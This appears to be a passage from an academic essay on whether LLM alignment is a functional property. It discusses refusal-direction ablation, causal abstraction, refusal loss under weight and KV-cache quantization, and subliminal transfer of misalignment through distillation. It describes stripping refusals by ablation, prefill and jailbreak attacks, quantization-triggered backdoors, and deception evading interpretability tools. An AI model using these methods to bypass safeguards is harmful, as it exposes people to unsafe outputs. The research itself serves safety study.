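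The danger in this flexibility is that a developer could blame any bad result on a lapse in ability and still claim that the model's goals are good. To guard against that, researchers need a way to identify the internal states in question without relying on the behavior they want to explain.

### Finding a state that plays a role

A state can carry information about something without the system using that information. The philosopher Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink available where someone printed it. A traveler uses only the first. Yetman proposes that an internal state represents a feature if it meets four conditions:

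1. The state carries information about the feature.
2. The system is able to use that information.
3. Using it enables the system to respond to the feature robustly, including when circumstances vary a little.
4. The state plays a causal role in the mechanisms that produce this response.

Without the fourth condition, almost everything would count as a representation of almost everything else. To test whether a state meets this condition, researchers have to change the state and see what happens, because observation alone is not enough.

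The best-known example concerns refusal. A network's activations at one step in its processing form a list of several thousand numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Researchers often suppose that a network encodes a concept as a direction in this space, so that the further a point lies in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a refusal direction in 13 chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights.

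They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged the activations for each group. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gave a vector r. They did this at every layer and at several positions after the instruction, then used further examples to choose the vector that best controlled refusal while changing the model little in other ways.

To remove the direction, they subtracted from every activation vector x the part that lies along it. If r̂ is r scaled to length 1, the new vector is

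x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂.

In two dimensions, let r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 5). Then x · r̂ = 3 + 4 = 7, and x′ = (5 − 4.2, 5 − 5.6) = (0.8, −0.6). The new vector has no component along r̂, since 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.

The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Removing the direction made them refuse much less often and give unsafe answers. Adding it to the activations made them refuse harmless instructions. One of Google's Gemma models declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

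This is good evidence for a functional claim. The 13 models have different weights and often different numbers of activations, so their vectors cannot be the same, but the same procedure finds a direction in each model that plays a similar role. In the terms of the multiple realizability debate, the role has at least 13 realizers. Kim would point out that all 13 models are transformers that companies trained to be safe in similar ways, so the finding may not extend to other kinds of model.

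### One refusal mechanism or many

Later work has complicated the result. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests, questions with missing information, tasks the model couldn't do, and questions that treated it as a human. In one model, the directions for the 11 kinds were typically about 53 to 66 degrees apart, and a few pairs were almost at right angles.

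Pushing the activations along any of these directions had much the same effect, though. The model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly affected how it refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for more context. The effects of removing a direction varied more. Without the safety direction, refusals of dangerous requests collapsed, but the models still refused roughly 30 to 50 percent of requests in categories unrelated to safety.

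Joad and colleagues then broke the activations down into smaller components. They found a core that many kinds of refusal share, along with components specific to particular topics and styles. So whether a model has one refusal mechanism or several depends partly on how finely we describe it. Bechtel and Mundale made the same point about brains. Anyone making a claim about functional organization should therefore specify how fine a description they are using.

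Refusing is also a different role from recognizing harm. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, describes a 2025 experiment in which Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for the two. A jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safety training, can suppress the refusal while the model still registers the request as harmful. Behavioral tests cannot easily distinguish this model from one that no longer recognizes harm, since both comply. To repair the model, a developer would need to know which role had failed.

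### Mapping an algorithm onto a network

A direction gives the role of one state, but claims about objectives or intentions involve several states that affect one another. The leading method for testing such claims is causal abstraction. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm, proposes which parts of the network correspond to its variables, and checks whether changing a part has the same effect as changing the matching variable. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) states the underlying idea that having a causal structure means that certain statements about what would happen under interventions are true.

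*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives a very small example. A network receives the inputs 0 and 1, meaning false and true. One of its hidden units takes the value −0.34, and its output is −1.2, which counts as false. Setting that unit to 1.34 changes the output to 0.48, which counts as true. In the matching algorithm, changing the first variable from false to true has the same effect.

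A slightly larger example comes from *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). A network adds three numbers, x, y and z. One hypothesis is that it first computes S = x + y and then adds z. To test it, we run the network on a base input b and a source input s. We copy the activations that supposedly store S from the source run into the base run, and let the network finish. The hypothesis passes if, for every pair b and s,

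network output for b, with the stored S from s = algorithm's output for b, with S from s.

Let the base input be 1, 2, 3 and the source input 4, 5, 9. If the copied activations store x + y, the network should now output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Other hypotheses predict other results:

| What the copied activations store | Network's output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 |
| x | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
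| x + y | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 |
| y + z | 1 + 5 + 9 = 15 |
| x + y + z | 18 |

The share of swaps that give the predicted output, called interchange intervention accuracy, measures how well the algorithm fits. The test also checks a form of conditional irrelevance. A source input of 2, 7, 1 also gives x + y = 9, so copying from it should still produce 12, even if the copied numbers differ.

This defines shared functional organization exactly. Two networks share it if the same algorithm maps onto both, however different their weights are. In practice, an algorithm often fits a network only partly. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) applies the method to GPT-2 small, an early language model, trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. It tests hypotheses about whether each layer has added none, two or all three of the numbers, and shows the problems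 that arise when such hypotheses are only partly faithful to the network.

An alignment claim could in principle have the same form. The algorithm might estimate the harm a request would do and refuse if the estimate exceeds a limit. We could test this by copying the harm estimate from a request about poison into a request about soup and seeing whether the model refuses to discuss soup. "Trying to do what the operator wants" would be much harder to test, because nobody has written down an algorithm for it as clear as the one for addition.

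### Networks that compensate for missing parts

Many experiments remove part of a network to find out what that part does, but this can mislead because networks often compensate. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind removed layers from a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Chinchilla while it completed factual statements. Some layers contributed a lot directly to the answer, but removing them changed it little because other layers typically restored about 70 percent of the original output. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random units and so encourages a network to develop backups.

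Part of this self-repair comes from normalization, which rescales the network's activations to a standard size before each block of calculations. Suppose the activations are (8, 6), where the first number supports the correct answer and the second serves another purpose. Their length is √(8² + 6²) = 10, so after rescaling, support for the answer is 8/10 = 0.8. If we remove a part that contributed (5, 2), the remainder is (3, 4), which has length 5. The network now divides by 5, so support falls to 3/5 = 0.6, rather than the 0.3 it would be if the network still divided by 10.

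In 2024 Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda measured this effect in Pythia-160M, a small language model. When they removed one attention head, rescaling accounted for about 30 percent of the self-repair on average. They treat the figure as rough, and it covers only the 2 percent of tokens for which the head mattered most.

A researcher who removes a part and sees no change cannot conclude that the part had no role, just as an airplane that can fly on one engine still uses both. One remedy is to swap activations between inputs, as causal abstraction does, because this usually changes the activations' overall size less than deleting them. Another is to assign the role to a group of parts instead of to one.

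Self-repair is more a problem for identifying roles than for the view that roles are what matter. If one layer takes over another's work and the model still recognizes harmful requests, the same role is now filled by a different component, as a functionalist would expect. In practice, though, a correct safety claim about one component can become irrelevant once another component does the same job.

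### Rocks and random networks

A deeper objection is that the method may find organization that is not there. By 1988 Putnam had turned against his own functional theory of mind and argued that any ordinary object, such as a rock, implements every program of a certain simple kind. John Searle argued similarly that the wall behind him was running a word processor, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules must have the right structure.

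The argument requires only that we can map physical states to program states however we like. Suppose a program goes through the states A, B, A, B. Over four seconds, a rock goes through four slightly different physical states, which we can label p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄. If we count p₁ and p₃ as A, and p₂ and p₄ as B, the rock has run the program.

Chalmers and others replied that a real computer must also be able to behave correctly in situations that did not happen. The mapping does not specify what the rock would have done with a different input. Causal abstraction seems to include this requirement, since it tests a network by changing its states and comparing the results.

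*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is not enough. Researchers rarely find a variable stored in a single group of units, so they use a map that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, swap values there, and convert back. Most studies allow only linear maps, which roughly means rotating the space, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. The paper proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, if the maps can be as complicated as we like, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task.

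Two of the assumptions explain why. One is that each layer's activations still identify the input, and the other is that some setting of those activations would produce each possible output. A sufficiently complicated map can then recover the input, work out what the algorithm would do, and choose activations that make the network give that answer, so the map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

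Their experiments go further than the theorem, because the networks did not need to be able to do the task. One task was to complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, for example, the answer is "Juana". The algorithm checks the order in which the names appear. Sutter and colleagues tested it on language models with 31 to 410 million weights, only the larger of which ever learned the task. With complicated maps, the algorithm fitted models of every size perfectly when their weights were still random.

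A related problem arises even without such extreme maps. According to Sutter and colleagues, Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that several algorithms can fit the same network. Sometimes this is harmless. For example, one task asks whether two pairs of items are both matched or both unmatched. One algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. Another checks only the left pair and does the rest in a single step. Both can fit the same network, but the second is just a less detailed version of the first. It would matter much more if "avoid harming people" and "avoid angering the developers" fitted a model equally well, because they require different actions when the developers ask for something harmful.

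### How far the replies go

One reply to the triviality objection is to allow only simple maps. When Sutter and colleagues used linear maps, the fit improved as the 410-million-weight model learned the task, as we would want from a measure of real organization. But restricting the maps to linear ones assumes that networks encode the relevant variables linearly, and there is growing evidence that they don't always. A linear map also sometimes fit better than the network's accuracy seemed to justify, so the map may have learned part of the task itself.

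A better test is whether a map works on new cases. In a further experiment with the sentences, Sutter and colleagues used one set of names to find the map and a different set to test it, and the fit was poor. A map that captures a real mechanism for tracking names should work for Maria as well as for Juana. Kim and Goodman applied the same standard to predictions about jade and emeralds. The test doesn't fully settle the matter, because some complicated maps also worked on new examples of a more familiar kind.

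The refusal direction is less vulnerable than a complicated map. Removing it takes one multiplication and one subtraction per number, using a vector made by averaging a few hundred examples. An operation this simple could not work out whether a request is harmful, so most of that computation must happen in the network. The result identifies a state that controls refusal, but leaves open whether the model refuses out of anything like concern for people.

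### Whether many realizers make safety claims unreliable

Some AI safety researchers argue that multiple realizability limits what anyone can conclude from studying mechanisms. They say this research depends on the assumptions that the structure of AI systems will stay stable enough for today's tools to keep working, and that facts about structure support reliable conclusions about safety. Both assumptions are doubtful if networks can produce the same behavior through many different activations and pathways.

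The argument applies most clearly to claims that something is absent. Suppose researchers know one mechanism by which models deceive users and confirm that a new model lacks it. The model could still deceive users by another mechanism. Developers might even cause this by training against the known mechanism while leaving in place whatever made deception useful. Further training could then favor a different mechanism that the researchers' tools do not detect.

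New architectures raise a similar problem. Mamba is a network that processes text differently from a transformer. Researchers showed in 2024 that its calculations are mathematically equivalent to a form of attention, but they had to adapt tools built for transformers before they could use that equivalence. We can therefore know that two systems share an organization without knowing where to find it in the second.

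These points seem right, but they count against drawing confident conclusions from current tools, not against the functional view itself. Saying that many mechanisms can realize deception already treats deception as something those mechanisms have in common. The argument also does little to undermine positive findings. If adding a vector to a particular build makes it refuse, that remains true of that build whatever other mechanisms exist.

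The problem is less serious if training produces only a few of the possible realizers, and Marks and colleagues give some reason to think it does. If post-training mostly reuses what a network learned about human characters, a deceptive Assistant should involve the same internal patterns as a deceptive person in a novel, and researchers can use existing novels to study those patterns. In one comparison, fewer than 1 percent of the patterns in a post-trained model were specific to it. Marks and colleagues caution that reused patterns may be easier to interpret, in which case researchers would find them more often than new ones. They also expect that much more post-training would give networks more opportunity to develop goals that do not come from any character.

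## What lower numerical precision changes

If alignment depends on how a model's processing is organized, it should survive a change that keeps every step of the computation and only makes the numbers coarser. Quantization comes closer to such a change than distillation or fine-tuning does. People who run a chat model on a laptop or phone usually run a 4-bit quantized copy, which a third party may have made, rather than the original that the developer tested.

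### Rounding to 4 bits

A common method divides the weights into groups of 64 and gives each group 16 evenly spaced values, running from its smallest weight to its largest. The software then replaces every weight with the nearest of these values. Suppose the weights in one group run from −0.30 to 0.45. Sixteen values have 15 gaps between them, so each step is 0.75/15 = 0.05. Four of the 64 weights might come out like this:

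| Original weight | Steps above the smallest | Nearest whole step | Rounded weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 8.4 | 8 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| 0.28 | 11.6 | 12 | 0.30 | +0.02 |
| 0.45 | 15 | 15 | 0.45 | 0 |

For each weight, the file stores only a whole step number, which takes 4 bits. It also stores two 16-bit numbers per group of weights to specify the scale, which adds half a bit per weight. With 8 bits there would be 255 steps instead of 15, so each step would be 17 times smaller.

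If a unit multiplies these four weights by the inputs 1, 3, 1 and 2 and adds the results, it gets 1.24 with the original weights and 1.20 with the rounded ones. A language model computes many such sums for every token, most over thousands of weights, and the rounding errors may cancel or build up. Under greedy decoding, the errors have no visible effect until the top two tokens are nearly tied. The rounded copy may then pick a different token from the original, which can change everything after it.

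### Different replies, same refusal rate

Much smaller errors than these can change a reply. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a large Qwen model given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times under greedy decoding produced 80 different replies. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". Only the batch size varied between runs. When the model added numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

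Neither birthplace makes the model more or less honest, so a difference between two replies is poor evidence of a difference in alignment. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) therefore compared rates over many requests. It gave the same requests to the original and compressed copies of three small chat models (Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B), and used 8-bit copies to show how much a nearly harmless change would alter the results.

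In one setting, Kaya took 562 harmful requests and supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each, a known way to weaken refusals. The 8-bit copies then reproduced the original's text for only 8, 35 and 7 percent of requests. Another language model judged whether each reply did what the request asked, and its verdict differed between original and copy for 3 to 10 percent of requests. These changes went in both directions, so the share of harmful replies moved by at most 1.2 percentage points, which chance could easily explain.

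Whether an 8-bit copy behaves like its original therefore depends on what we count as behavior. Their exact replies differ, but none of Kaya's 8-bit copies complied significantly more or less often than its original after the study corrected for multiple comparisons. Polger and Shapiro would probably not call this multiple realization, because the copy performs the same steps with slightly different numbers. The two are more like corkscrews of different colors than devices that do the same job in different ways.

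### Two shifts in opposite directions

Some rates did change in the 4-bit copies. Kaya tested them on 400 jailbreak prompts, separate from the 200 on which Kaya had first noticed an effect, without supplying any of the reply. The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0 percent of the 400 prompts and its 4-bit copy with 34.8 percent. The original alone complied with 54 prompts, and the 4-bit copy alone with 13. The 8-bit copy showed no clear change.

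The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, 15.2 percent compared with 9.5 percent for the original, while its refusals of plainly worded harmless requests hardly changed. The apparent improvement in safety therefore seems to come from the copy reacting more strongly to a style of writing, not from recognizing harm better. The comparison on harmless requests was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

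Qwen2.5-3B shifted the other way. When Kaya supplied the start of a compliant reply, the original model continued into harmful content for 18.0 percent of requests and the 4-bit copy for 24.2 percent. By Kaya's own labels, the increase was 19.4 points instead of 6.2, with a wide margin of error. The two sets of labels differed most on replies that hit the length limit just as they began to comply. Qwen2.5-3B showed no clear shift on the jailbreak prompts, and Qwen3-4B showed none in either setting.

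The original and 4-bit builds of Llama-3.2-3B are a real example of the pair that the conditional irrelevance test requires. When the start of the reply was supplied, both builds complied in 30.6 percent of cases, but on the jailbreak prompts their rates differed by ten points. The number format can therefore still matter once we know the first rate, which a tester who ran only the first test might miss.

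### The size of the error or its pattern

Kaya tested whether the size of the errors in a model's weights is enough to determine how its behavior changes, by making copies with errors as large as the real rounding errors but in a different pattern. If size is enough, a developer could measure the model's reaction once and use it to predict the model's behavior in any 4-bit format.

Kaya reversed the error in some of these copies. In the small example, the weights 0.12 and 0.28 would become 0.14 and 0.26, and the unit's sum would be 1.28 instead of 1.20. Other copies had the errors shuffled among the weights of a group. If the first and last weights received the errors −0.02 and +0.02, the sum would be 1.26. A third kind used random noise. Kaya also applied half and twice the real error. The table shows how many percentage points compliance moved from the original's rate.

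| Error applied to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, start of reply supplied | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Real error, reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled or random errors, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Real error | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

Reversing the error reversed the sign of both estimates. Neither reversed copy differs clearly from the original, but both differ clearly from the real 4-bit copy. Random errors of this size can move the model either way, even though the averages are near zero. The six copies of Llama with random errors ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points.

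Kaya concludes that both shifts depend on the specific rounding error, but the evidence is clearer for Qwen2.5-3B than for Llama. The part of Llama's shift that changes sign with the error is half the difference between its real and reversed results, (−10.3 − 3.7)/2 = −7.0. The part that doesn't change sign is half their sum, (−10.3 + 3.7)/2 = −3.3. So up to a third of the shift may be a general tendency of this model to refuse more when its weights are disturbed. Two other results also suggest this tendency. The three shuffled copies averaged −4.8 points, and a different 4-bit format, MXFP4, lowered compliance by 16.0 points, although its errors have almost nothing in common with those of the first format.

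Results varied by format. Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format from llama.cpp, did not change either model's compliance. It uses 5 bits per weight once the scales are included, but another format that also uses 5 made Qwen2.5-3B 4.1 points more compliant, so the bit count does not explain the difference. A standard quality check, which measures the probability a model gives to ordinary text, would have missed the change in Llama. With half the actual rounding error, that probability fell by only about 0.5 percent per token, but Llama was already 5.8 points less compliant.

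### Quality scores and refusals

People who compress models usually check only whether the copy is still capable. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether that check is enough on 51 combinations of a model and a number format. In nine, the quality of ordinary text stayed within 2 points of the original or improved, while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 points. The largest drop was in a copy of Llama-3.2-1B made with GPTQ, whose quality score rose by 8.5 points. GPTQ and a similar method, AWQ, produced seven of the nine. The Q4_K_M format produced none, though one of its six copies failed the study's wider safety checks.

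Kadadekar and Kaya both tested AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama-3.2-3B. In Kadadekar's tests, the copies refused 23 and 21 points less often. In Kaya's, the AWQ copy showed no clear change, and the GPTQ copy complied with jailbreak prompts 5.2 points less often. The studies used different requests and different files, since GPTQ is a method that can produce many sets of numbers. Kaya left out a GPTQ copy of Qwen2.5-3B because it was so badly damaged.

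Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, 2025) also found that a quantization method's effect depends on the model. According to Kaya, they scored 66 quantized variants and found no method that was consistently the safest. An attacker can also prepare a model to behave well at full precision and badly after rounding, so when a model comes from an untrusted source, good test results at full precision are weak evidence of how its rounded copies will behave.

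These results partly support the behavioral view. Counting refusals revealed changes that measures of quality and file size missed, so behavior seems to be the right thing to measure. But "Llama-3.2-3B refuses most jailbreak prompts" doesn't describe every copy equally well, because the original complies with 45 percent, one 4-bit copy with 35 percent, and other copies with other shares. A behavioral claim therefore has to specify the build. It also has to specify the kind of request, since Qwen2.5-3B changed in one setting and not in the other.

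Developers may be able to restore a quantized model's original behavior without restoring its original weights. *Assessing Safety Risks and Quantization-aware Safety Patching for Quantized Large Language Models* presents a method that adjusts quantized models until their safety scores match those of the originals. If the match holds on new requests, a claim about the original model's refusals could also apply to the repaired copy, even though their weights differ.

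### Compressing only the cache

Someone who thinks alignment is a property of the weights can accept everything so far. They can say that rounding changes the weights, so a 4-bit copy is a different model and needs its own tests. This argument doesn't apply when the weights stay the same.

In long conversations, the cache of activations from earlier tokens can take up more memory than anything else, so services store it in fewer bits. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, compressed only this cache. They left the weights of eleven models at 16 bits and used 1,894 prompts from five test sets. Their main measure was the share of a model's original refusals that turned into compliance. These are the results for four of the models on one set of harmful requests:

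| Model | Refusals lost at 4 bits | At 3 bits | At 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 90% | 81% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 15% | 17% | 80% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.8% | 1.7% | 58% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.2% | 0.8% | 92% |

Each model has its own threshold, so no single number of bits above 2 separates safe from unsafe here. The losses also have different causes. At 6 bits, Qwen's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, had risen 1,803-fold, so the model had lost far more than its refusals. Mistral's perplexity rose by only 3 percent at 4 bits, so an operator monitoring perplexity would have seen nothing wrong.

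Mistral's overall refusal rate, though, may have fallen by less than its 15.2 percent figure suggests. Mistral had refused 328 of 520 requests, and 50 of those refusals (15.2 percent) turned into compliance. The measure ignores any of the other 192 requests that changed from compliance to refusal. Some may have, since Kaya's 8-bit copies changed many verdicts in both directions with no net effect. Changes of that kind could not explain Qwen's 90 percent.

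At 2-bit precision, some models could no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Yi-1.5-9B refused 85 percent of harmless requests, up from 2 percent, and complied with 55 percent of the harmful requests it had previously refused.

### Why refusals might be fragile

Xu and colleagues offer an explanation for cases like Mistral's. Let h be a list of d activations, and suppose that refusal depends only on the part of h that lies along r particular directions. Call that part h_S. Rounding adds noise with the same variance σ² in every direction. The ratio of signal to noise is then

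‖h‖² / (dσ²) for the activations as a whole, and ‖h_S‖² / (rσ²) for the refusal directions.

The second ratio equals the first multiplied by

α = (‖h_S‖² / r) / (‖h‖² / d).

α is the average energy (squared activation) of the refusal directions divided by the average over all directions. Suppose these averages are 1 and 100, so α is 0.01. If the noise has a variance of 0.25, the signal-to-noise ratio is 100/0.25 = 400 overall but only 1/0.25 = 4 for the refusal directions, a hundred times lower. Perplexity depends on all the directions, so it could stay almost the same while refusals fail.

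The algebra is correct, but the explanation works only if α is as small as Xu and colleagues suggest. They infer that it lies between 0.001 and 0.01 because such values would account for the gap between perplexity and refusals, but they do not measure it. If the refusal directions carry average energy, α is 1 and they are no more fragile than the rest, however few there are.

They have better evidence for a related problem, which arises when many activations share one scale. If the widest range among them is R and the format has b bits, each step is R/(2ᵇ − 1). With R = 150 and 4 bits, each step is 10. An activation that matters for refusal but only varies between 0 and 3 would always round to 0. With its own scale, it would have steps of 0.2.

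To test this, Xu and colleagues gave each group of 64 activations its own scale. This reduced Gemma-2-9B's losses at 2 bits from 92 percent to 2.7 percent. It reduced Qwen-2.5-7B's losses at 4 bits only from 90 to 88 percent, but keeping the cache of that model's first two layers at 16 bits reduced them to 1.9 percent. Because these experiments changed the supposed cause and the refusals came back, they are much stronger evidence than the energy argument.

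### The same weights on different machines

These experiments are a serious problem for the view that alignment belongs to the weights alone. Qwen-2.5-7B went from refusing almost every harmful request to refusing few of them, with no change to its weights. A defender of that view can add the cache format to the standard conditions of the claim, but has to state it precisely, because "runs with an 8-bit cache" covers formats with very different results. In vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, Qwen lost 30.3 percent of its refusals with one 8-bit cache format and 7.1 percent with another. In a simulation with evenly spaced 8-bit values, it lost 0.2 percent.

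Runtimes can also differ by accident. In August and September 2025, users complained of poor replies from Claude models, and Anthropic traced the problem to three infrastructure faults. InfoQ reports that a routing error affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. A misconfigured server corrupted the output of three models on Google's chips. The third fault, a compiler bug on the same type of chip, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the software mixed two levels of numerical precision and sometimes dropped the most probable token, even at temperature 0.

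The complaints were about quality, not safety. But if the dropped token had been the start of a refusal, the model would have had to begin its reply differently, and refusals are easiest to disrupt at the beginning of a reply.

Even a runtime with no faults affects test results. *Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model whose accuracy varied by about 9 percent under greedy decoding when only the hardware and batch size changed.

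All of this favors making claims about the deployed system, since that includes the cache format and the chips. But because the layers interact, a system-level claim needs a test of the complete system. Xu and colleagues added a system prompt that told models to refuse harmful requests. At 4 bits, the prompt cut Mistral-7B's losses from 15.2 to 0.6 percent. At 2 bits, the same prompt raised LLaMA-3.1-8B's losses from 58 to 74 percent. They attribute this to the cache also storing the system prompt, so that compression damages the instructions too. A tester who had measured the effects of the prompt and compression separately could not have predicted this by adding them.

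### What stays the same inside the network

A functionalist would hope that lower precision changes the internal states responsible for refusal when, and only when, it changes behavior, but so far the two kinds of change match poorly.

Kadadekar measured the refusal direction in the original models and in their AWQ and GPTQ copies. In every copy, the direction stayed nearly parallel to the original's, with a cosine above 0.97, even when the refusal rate had collapsed. Kaya measured how far each copy's activations moved along the direction. The activations of the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B moved away from refusal, as its behavior would suggest, and those of the copy with the reversed error moved slightly toward it. But one of the random-noise copies moved away from refusal nearly as far without becoming clearly more compliant. In Llama, the copy with twice the real error refused the most, yet its activations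 moved toward compliance.

*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models recognize danger rather than whether they refuse. It estimates which words a model's activations make available just before it starts to reply, and counts those about danger and refusal. The score is the probability that a dangerous request produces more such words than a harmless request with alarming wording, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Across six models, 8-bit rounding changed the score by about 0.01 at most. At 4 bits, Qwen3-1.7B's score fell from 0.895 to 0.854, but its rate of harmful replies also fell slightly, from 20.4 to 18.8 percent.

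Someone had deliberately removed the refusal direction from one of the six models. Rounding that model to 4 bits raised its score from 0.59 to 0.68 and slightly reduced its harmful replies. Prosvirnin and colleagues suggest that the removal relied on a precise edit to the weights, which rounding partly erased.

These results show that a claim such as "this model has a refusal direction" or "this model recognizes danger" can remain true while the model's refusals change. This is consistent with the functional view, because such claims leave out how strongly a state has to be active to produce a refusal. Xu and colleagues give a simple model of this. Suppose a network refuses when some internal quantity exceeds a threshold, and for a given request the quantity exceeds it by a margin m. If rounding adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation s, the chance of losing the refusal is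 Φ(−m/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a margin of 2s the chance is about 2 percent, and for a margin of s/2 it is about 31 percent. Two models could therefore have the same mechanism and refuse the same requests at full precision, yet lose very different numbers of refusals to rounding.

Kaya cites a 2026 study by Muhammed Razan and Gademsetti Shivam, which found that 4-bit rounding breaks the refusals that had the smallest margins at full precision, meaning those the model held most weakly. Their noise model predicted too few changes, so margins are probably not the whole explanation. A functional claim meant to hold after quantization should still include margins, because a list of internal states and their roles does not show how much rounding a refusal can withstand.

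## What a student model inherits through distillation

A 4-bit copy keeps roughly the weights of the original, but a student model trained by distillation may share none of its teacher's weights. It can start from random numbers or from another company's model and learn only from the teacher's outputs. Checking whether it still acquires the teacher's tendencies is therefore close to a laboratory test of multiple realization.

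### Owls in number sequences

The best-known experiments began with students that were copies of their teachers. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, announced that such a student can acquire a teacher's tendencies from data that seem to have no connection with them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) give the full account in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. Their main experiment went as follows:

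1. They gave GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, a system prompt telling it that it loved owls. This was the teacher.
2. They had the teacher continue lists of numbers 30,000 times, and discarded every reply that broke the required number format.
3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the system prompt. This was the student.
4. They asked the student to name its favorite animal, using 50 different wordings.

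GPT-4.1 nano picked owls 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher without the system prompt, or from teachers that preferred other animals, caused no comparable shift.

Students inherited harmful tendencies too. In one test, the teacher was a GPT-4.1 model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. Cloud and colleagues also removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the training data. The student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10 percent of neutral questions, compared with none for the original GPT-4.1 and less than 1 percent for students of well-behaved teachers. In another version, the student learned from the same teacher's solutions to school math problems, after a filter removed the 56 percent that were wrong or looked suspicious. About 8 percent of this student's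 answers were still misaligned, including some that recommended murder.

Cloud and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the numbers contain a reference to owls that people cannot see. When they put the same data in GPT-4.1 nano's prompt instead of training the model on them, its preferences did not change. The effect also generally did not occur when the teacher and student were different models, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 nano, although both should be able to read a message about owls. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started training from the same weights.

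### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose a teacher and a student start with identical weights, and the teacher takes one small training step toward some goal. The student then takes one small step toward imitating the teacher's outputs, on any inputs. The student's step will either be at right angles to the teacher's or point partly in the same direction, and in the second case the student also improves at what the teacher was trained to do.

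A model with two weights shows how this works. Let its output for an input (a, b) be aw₁ + bw₂. The question about owls is the input (1, 1), and a higher output means a stronger preference for owls. The request for numbers is the input (1, 0). The teacher and the student both start with both weights at 0.

- Training on the owl question moves the teacher's weights to (0.1, 0.1), so its output for that question rises from 0 to 0.2. Its output for the number request also changes, from 0 to 0.1, because both outputs depend on w₁.
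- The student learns to imitate the teacher on the number request alone. With a step size of 0.5 and half the squared difference as the error, w₁ moves by 0.5 × (0.1 − 0) = 0.05.
- The student's output for the owl question is now 0.05, although it never saw that question in training.

More generally, let d be the teacher's step and x the input. The student's step is a positive multiple of (d · x)x, so its dot product with the teacher's step is a positive multiple of (d · x)², which cannot be negative. Large networks are more complicated, but they behave in nearly the same way when the student and teacher start from the same parameters and the step is small enough.

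A student with a different starting point might use its weights differently. If the question about owls corresponded to the input (−1, 1) in that student, the same step would lower its preference for owls.

The theorem covers a single small step toward the teacher's full outputs. The language-model experiments used many steps and filtered samples, so the theorem does not guarantee their results. It also gives the direction of the change but not its size, so the change could be too small to notice.

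A student may not need to start with the teacher's weights if it first learns to imitate the untrained teacher. In a smaller experiment, the teacher was a network that recognized handwritten digits and had 50 extra outputs with no assigned purpose. The student learned to copy only those extra outputs, on images of random noise, and became good at recognizing digits. This worked when the student started with the teacher's initial weights. It also worked, though less well, when the student started with different weights, and even a different architecture, but had first learned to imitate the untrained teacher's extra outputs.

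In 2025, Cloud and colleagues said that subliminal learning occurs only when teacher and student share a base model. The 2026 version of their paper adds the case where the two models' initial behavior has been matched. This is a difficulty for a view based purely on weights, because similar behavior can partly substitute for identical weights.

### Wolves under one prompt and not another

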